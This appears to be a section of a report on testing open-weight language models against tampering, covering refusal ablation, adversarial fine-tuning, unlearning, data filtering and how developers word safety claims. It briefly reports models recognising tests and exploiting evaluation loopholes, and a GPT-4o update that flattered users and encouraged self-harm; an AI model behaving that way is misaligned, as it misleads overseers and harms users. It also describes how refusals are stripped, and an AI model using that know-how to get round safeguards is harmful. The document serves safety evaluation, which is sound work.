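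A refusal rate measured on the original weights applies to people who use the model without altering it. It matters for them because a model that refuses will not give dangerous instructions to a teenager who asks on impulse. But someone determined to get harmful answers can edit the model or download an edited copy.

Young measured how often models refused the same 972 harmful requests before and after editing. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026, refused 89.9 per cent of them, while an edited copy that anyone could download refused 1.4 per cent. Olmo-3.1-32B refused 84.1 per cent, and a public edited copy refused 0.7 per cent.

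The original refusal rate does not show which of two models will hold up better. OLMo-2-32B refused 83.2 per cent of the requests, almost the same share as its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B. After Young applied the same form of refusal ablation to both, the older model refused 3.6 per cent and the newer one 65.0 per cent.

A tampering evaluation tests the altered model instead. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say testers should consider attackers who fine-tune the model, edit its weights, steer its internal activity as it runs, or delete parts of the network. There is no standard procedure yet, and results can depend heavily on how the testers set up the attack. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary evaluations.

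Testers need to try several attacks, because a model can resist one and offer almost no resistance to another. After Young applied a basic form of ablation to Gemma-4-31B, the model still refused 90.1 per cent of requests, slightly more than the original did. A different kind of edit reduced the refusal rate to 0.6 per cent. A developer who had tried only the basic form could have claimed in good faith that the model was robust.

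Research teams can also reach opposite conclusions about models from one family. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues found that Qwen3 lost no refusals under their version of the attack (*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, 2025). Muhamed and colleagues later removed most of Qwen3 8B's refusals. People can remove a safeguard if even one attack works, so a failed attack proves only that the particular attempt did not work.

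How strong a safeguard appears also depends on who attacks it. Designers of defences against fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack such defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. A step can use several examples, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but outside testers clearly find weaknesses that the designers missed.

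### Willingness and ability

A model that no longer refuses may still be bad at the task. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and ability separately in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks, and 10 requests for help with misuse. Removing the refusal direction while the models ran raised the share of misuse requests they complied with from 0.10 to 0.47, but their average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

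The two scores come from different requests. The security score covers defensive work, and the misuse score only records whether the model described a procedure instead of refusing. Nobody graded whether those answers would have helped an attacker, so the scores don't show that the models' answers to harmful requests were useless.

The edit also could not unlock much ability, because most of the models' failures on the security tasks were not refusals. The original models refused only 17 per cent of the tasks, and the edited ones refused 11 per cent. The misuse result comes from just 30 answers, of which about 3 counted as unsafe before the edit and 14 after it.

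Training made a much bigger difference to ability. After David and Gervais fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of authorised security work, the average security score reached 0.87, while unsafe compliance was only 0.13. An attacker with suitable examples could train a model on harmful tasks in the same way. Testers who only remove a model's refusals may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from it.

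The original model sometimes refuses so consistently that nobody can tell how able it is. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, asked code-writing models to produce insecure code. The original 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, so none of its answers contained valid code. After ablation, 95 per cent did on one test set and 96.7 per cent on another. Carleo and colleagues attribute this increase entirely to compliance. How often the edited models succeeded in inserting a vulnerability depended on their size.

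Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, used larger and more recent models. They tested models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and GLM, against edited copies on tasks that require an AI agent to exploit software flaws in a sandbox. Three of the four comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the edited GLM model solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original solved 22.

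That result may not reflect ability that refusals had been hiding. The researchers found no refusals in the excerpts they checked from the original models' runs, though the excerpts left out some of the text and so may have missed some. Other people had made the edited copies and may have changed more than refusals. The original GLM model also did better than an edited one when outside companies ran the same 120 tasks with a different setup. A developer can't assume that removing refusals will unlock a fixed amount of ability, or none, and has to measure the altered model on the tasks that matter.

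### What developers have disclosed

Few developers publish such measurements. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Much of their review describes the field in 2025, so they may have missed a newer model.

OpenAI's tests measured ability more than refusals. The company trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and these copies stayed below its threshold for high capability.

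This is the most useful kind of evidence for an open release, because it still applies even if someone removes every refusal. But it covers only the training methods OpenAI tried in 2025, and an attacker who uses gpt-oss in 2027 will have better ones. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above what the developer advertised.

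In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with the larger of its open gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

Models' abilities have also become harder to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

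Some developers have disclosed much less. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations noted that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Outside researchers can test such models only after release, too late to affect the decision to release them.

### Whether newer models hold up better

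Developers might hope to claim that their safeguards are at least improving. One developer of removal tools has reported that direction-based methods, which remove one or a few refusal directions, increasingly fail on the latest models. Young could check this because the ten models he edited form five pairs, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He used several direction-based methods and a newer kind of edit that adjusts the weights more broadly.

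The table shows how much more often the newer model in each pair refused harmful requests than the older one, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer model refused less often. The direction-based column shows the average across the methods in that group.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the broader edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
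| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from about 1 point below to 37 points above those of the older models. The tool developer's claim fits the OLMo pair well but not the Mistral pair, where the newer model refused far more often before the edits and no more often afterward. The 37-point gap in the OLMo pair disappeared when Young used the broader edit.

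Some of these differences may be noise. Young ran each edit only once on the four larger pairs. On the small Qwen pair he repeated every edit with a different random starting point, and the refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points and in one case by 25. The 14-point difference after the broader edit shrank to zero. He used these repeats to make two estimates of the noise for the larger models, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits clearly exceeded both.

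The choice of requests can also reverse a result. About a fifth of the harmful requests were malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on these requests, but 7 points lower on requests from public test sets. A developer could make the newer model look either more or less resistant to the edits than the older one by truthfully reporting only one of these figures.

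Young also limited each attack to an automatic search of 100 attempts, and he kept only versions that behaved much like the original model on harmless requests. For the larger models, a direction-based search typically took 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and a search for the broader edit took 81. Of eight edited copies that other people published, four refused less than his best version of the same model. His figures therefore show how much refusal survived a modest attack, and a stronger one may leave much less.

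The automatic classifier used to count refusals is another source of error. Young used WildGuard and did not have people check its decisions on edited models. WildGuard comes from the same developer as the OLMo models, but a classifier from a different developer put the OLMo increase at 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so that result does not depend on WildGuard alone. However, counting stock refusal phrases gave rates that differed from WildGuard's by an average of 7 points per model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

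Agnihotri and colleagues compared automatic judges with people on ten requests put to 20 models. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human counts, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A simple phrase search had a correlation of about 0.75, and it often mistook a disclaimer for a refusal when the model went on to answer. One open model they tried as a judge had a negative correlation, so it tended to count more refusals where people counted fewer. Ten requests are too few to settle which judge is best, but they are enough to show that a bad choice of judge can invalidate a result.

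Even a perfect count of refusals would not show how many answers were harmful. When Young's larger edited models did not refuse, a separate classifier labelled only about three-quarters of their answers as harmful.

### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

Kuo and colleagues argue that robust safety requires removing dangerous knowledge, since refusal training leaves it in the model. Developers can try to do this by applying unlearning to a finished model or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

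In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested methods for removing abilities from finished models. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about film directors and the ability to program in Perl. They wanted a method that would remove one ability, leave related ones intact and survive both fine-tuning and ablation. None of the methods did all three in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

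Editing a single layer of the network removed much of the model's ability in the programming language Perl while sparing Python and Bash. In each of five runs, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost. Editing every layer did more collateral damage. In eight of ten runs, the model's ability in Bash fell too far before its ability in Perl had fallen enough.

Proud and Fram also showed that asking only direct questions can miss knowledge a model still has. Two models refused all 159 direct questions about geography. The researchers also had a weaker model suggest possible answers, and asked the two models about each one separately. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the two models picked it 90.8 per cent of the time. This gave an attacker little, because the weaker model did about as well by itself.

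Testers should also use the exact file that people will download. Developers often train a model at higher precision and then round its weights for release, which can erase small changes to them. Proud and Fram found that rounding removed 82 per cent of the ability that one very gentle fine-tuning attack had restored. It removed almost none of what stronger attacks had restored, so rounding is no defence, but testing the wrong version can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is.

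Filtering the training data is more promising. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that filtering works best for whole areas of science or engineering. It works less well for general behaviour, such as toxicity, and for narrow scientific topics. One filter against material on biological threats needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

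A filtered model can also get missing knowledge from its user. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. An attacker may be able to supply such texts by connecting the model to a search engine.

Changing the training data can make refusals harder to remove. Agnihotri and colleagues applied ablation to versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different data. One version had learned from text that had passed a safety filter and from dangerous passages rewritten as warnings or lessons. It refused more harmful requests than any other version before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The version whose training data also included refusal examples and labels marking harmful text kept nearly all of its refusals. They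 conclude that training only on refusals is the most fragile approach, but none of their versions had refusal examples as its only safety measure, so their evidence for this conclusion is indirect.

A model that lacks harmful knowledge can also learn it quickly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that the amount of harmful information in the weights cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to recover a harmful ability. They constructed a model that contained no information about the harmful task and learned it in a single training step.

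A tiny model shows why. Suppose its output is the product of two weights, a and b. A small training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so the output changes roughly in proportion to:

a² + b²

If a model's output is the product of two weights, a small training step changes the output roughly in proportion to the sum of the weights' squares. With weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6 and the sum is 13. With weights of 6 and 1, the output is still 6, but the sum is 37, so the same training step changes the output almost three times as much. An attacker can sometimes change a real model's weights in a similar way, making it learn faster without changing its answers.

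Rosati and colleagues tested two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on questions about hazardous biology. After 293 training updates, the filtered model answered 58.5 per cent of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. When the researchers rearranged the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning, it answered 69.3 per cent correctly.

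The filter may still have helped a little. On questions unseen in training, the rearranged model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 60.0. Each score is the average of only three runs, which varied by several points, so the gap may be noise. Either way, a developer can't cite data filtering as proof of tamper resistance, and still has to measure how quickly an attacker could restore the missing ability. Even a model that resists thousands of training steps may not be safe, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

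### What official texts assume

Official texts differ in how much they expect from safeguards that users can remove. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues assume that people will alter open models, and compare filtering with later defences by how well each survives harmful fine-tuning. Their report summarises evidence without recommending specific policies. They note that most efforts to manage AI risks are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices law.

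The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on what developers do before release. The final version, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Centre for Future Generations, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It acknowledges that developers of open models can hardly monitor misuse afterwards, so it encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

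This is a reasonable response to the difficulty of monitoring, but it relies more on safeguards that users can remove, such as refusal training. Relying more on them makes sense only if developers also test their safeguards against tampering and include the results in the documentation.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open model weights in 2024, which Casper and colleagues cite on the benefits of open models and on monitoring misuse and user feedback after release. Monitoring is useful even if anyone can remove a model's refusals, but it must rely on indirect signs, such as edited copies on Hugging Face. According to Centre for Future Generations, as of July 2025 the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and developers had no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release one.

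### A poor claim and a sound one

Without a common standard, the wording of a developer's claim matters a good deal. Here is a poor one:

> Our model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and resists abliteration, so it is safe to release openly.

The 98 per cent figure applies only to the unaltered model. "Resists abliteration" could mean that one weak attack failed once. The release's safety depends mostly on what the model could do without its refusals, which the developer doesn't mention.

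A sound claim for an invented model might read:

> We tested the exact weights we are releasing. We tried to remove the model's refusals with two kinds of weight edit and with fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples. We spent up to $2,000 on each attack and ran it three times. After the most successful run, the model refused 3 per cent of 900 harmful requests from three sources. Two automatic judges scored the answers, and human reviewers agreed with them on 92 per cent of a sample of 150. Users should assume that anyone can remove this model's refusals. We also spent $2,000 training the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology tasks. It then scored 44 per cent on our test, and the best open model already available scored 43 per cent after the same training. We would not release a model that scored above 60 per cent. We did not test larger budgets or give the model search tools.

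Readers can check this claim and see what it doesn't cover. In making it, the developer admits that the refusals failed and bases the case for release on the model's limited ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer also compares the model with the best open model already available and with a fixed limit, and a series of releases needs both comparisons.

Several parts of the claim follow the minimum audit that Young proposes. He recommends at least two kinds of edit, repeated runs, requests from more than one source and at least two automatic judges. Testers should also report results for more than one limit on how far an edit may change the model, and check whether the editing damaged the model's other abilities. People should review about 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree, because two judges can make the same mistake. Most of his searches took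 less than an hour and a half, so any company that can train a large model can afford to repeat them. His audit does not cover fine-tuning, so a developer has to add that separately.

If the refusals survive, the developer should still say only that particular attacks, run on a particular budget, failed to remove them. Calling the model "tamper-resistant" would claim more than any such test can show. Someone may find a stronger attack a month after the release, and the developer can then correct its claim, though it can't take back the weights.
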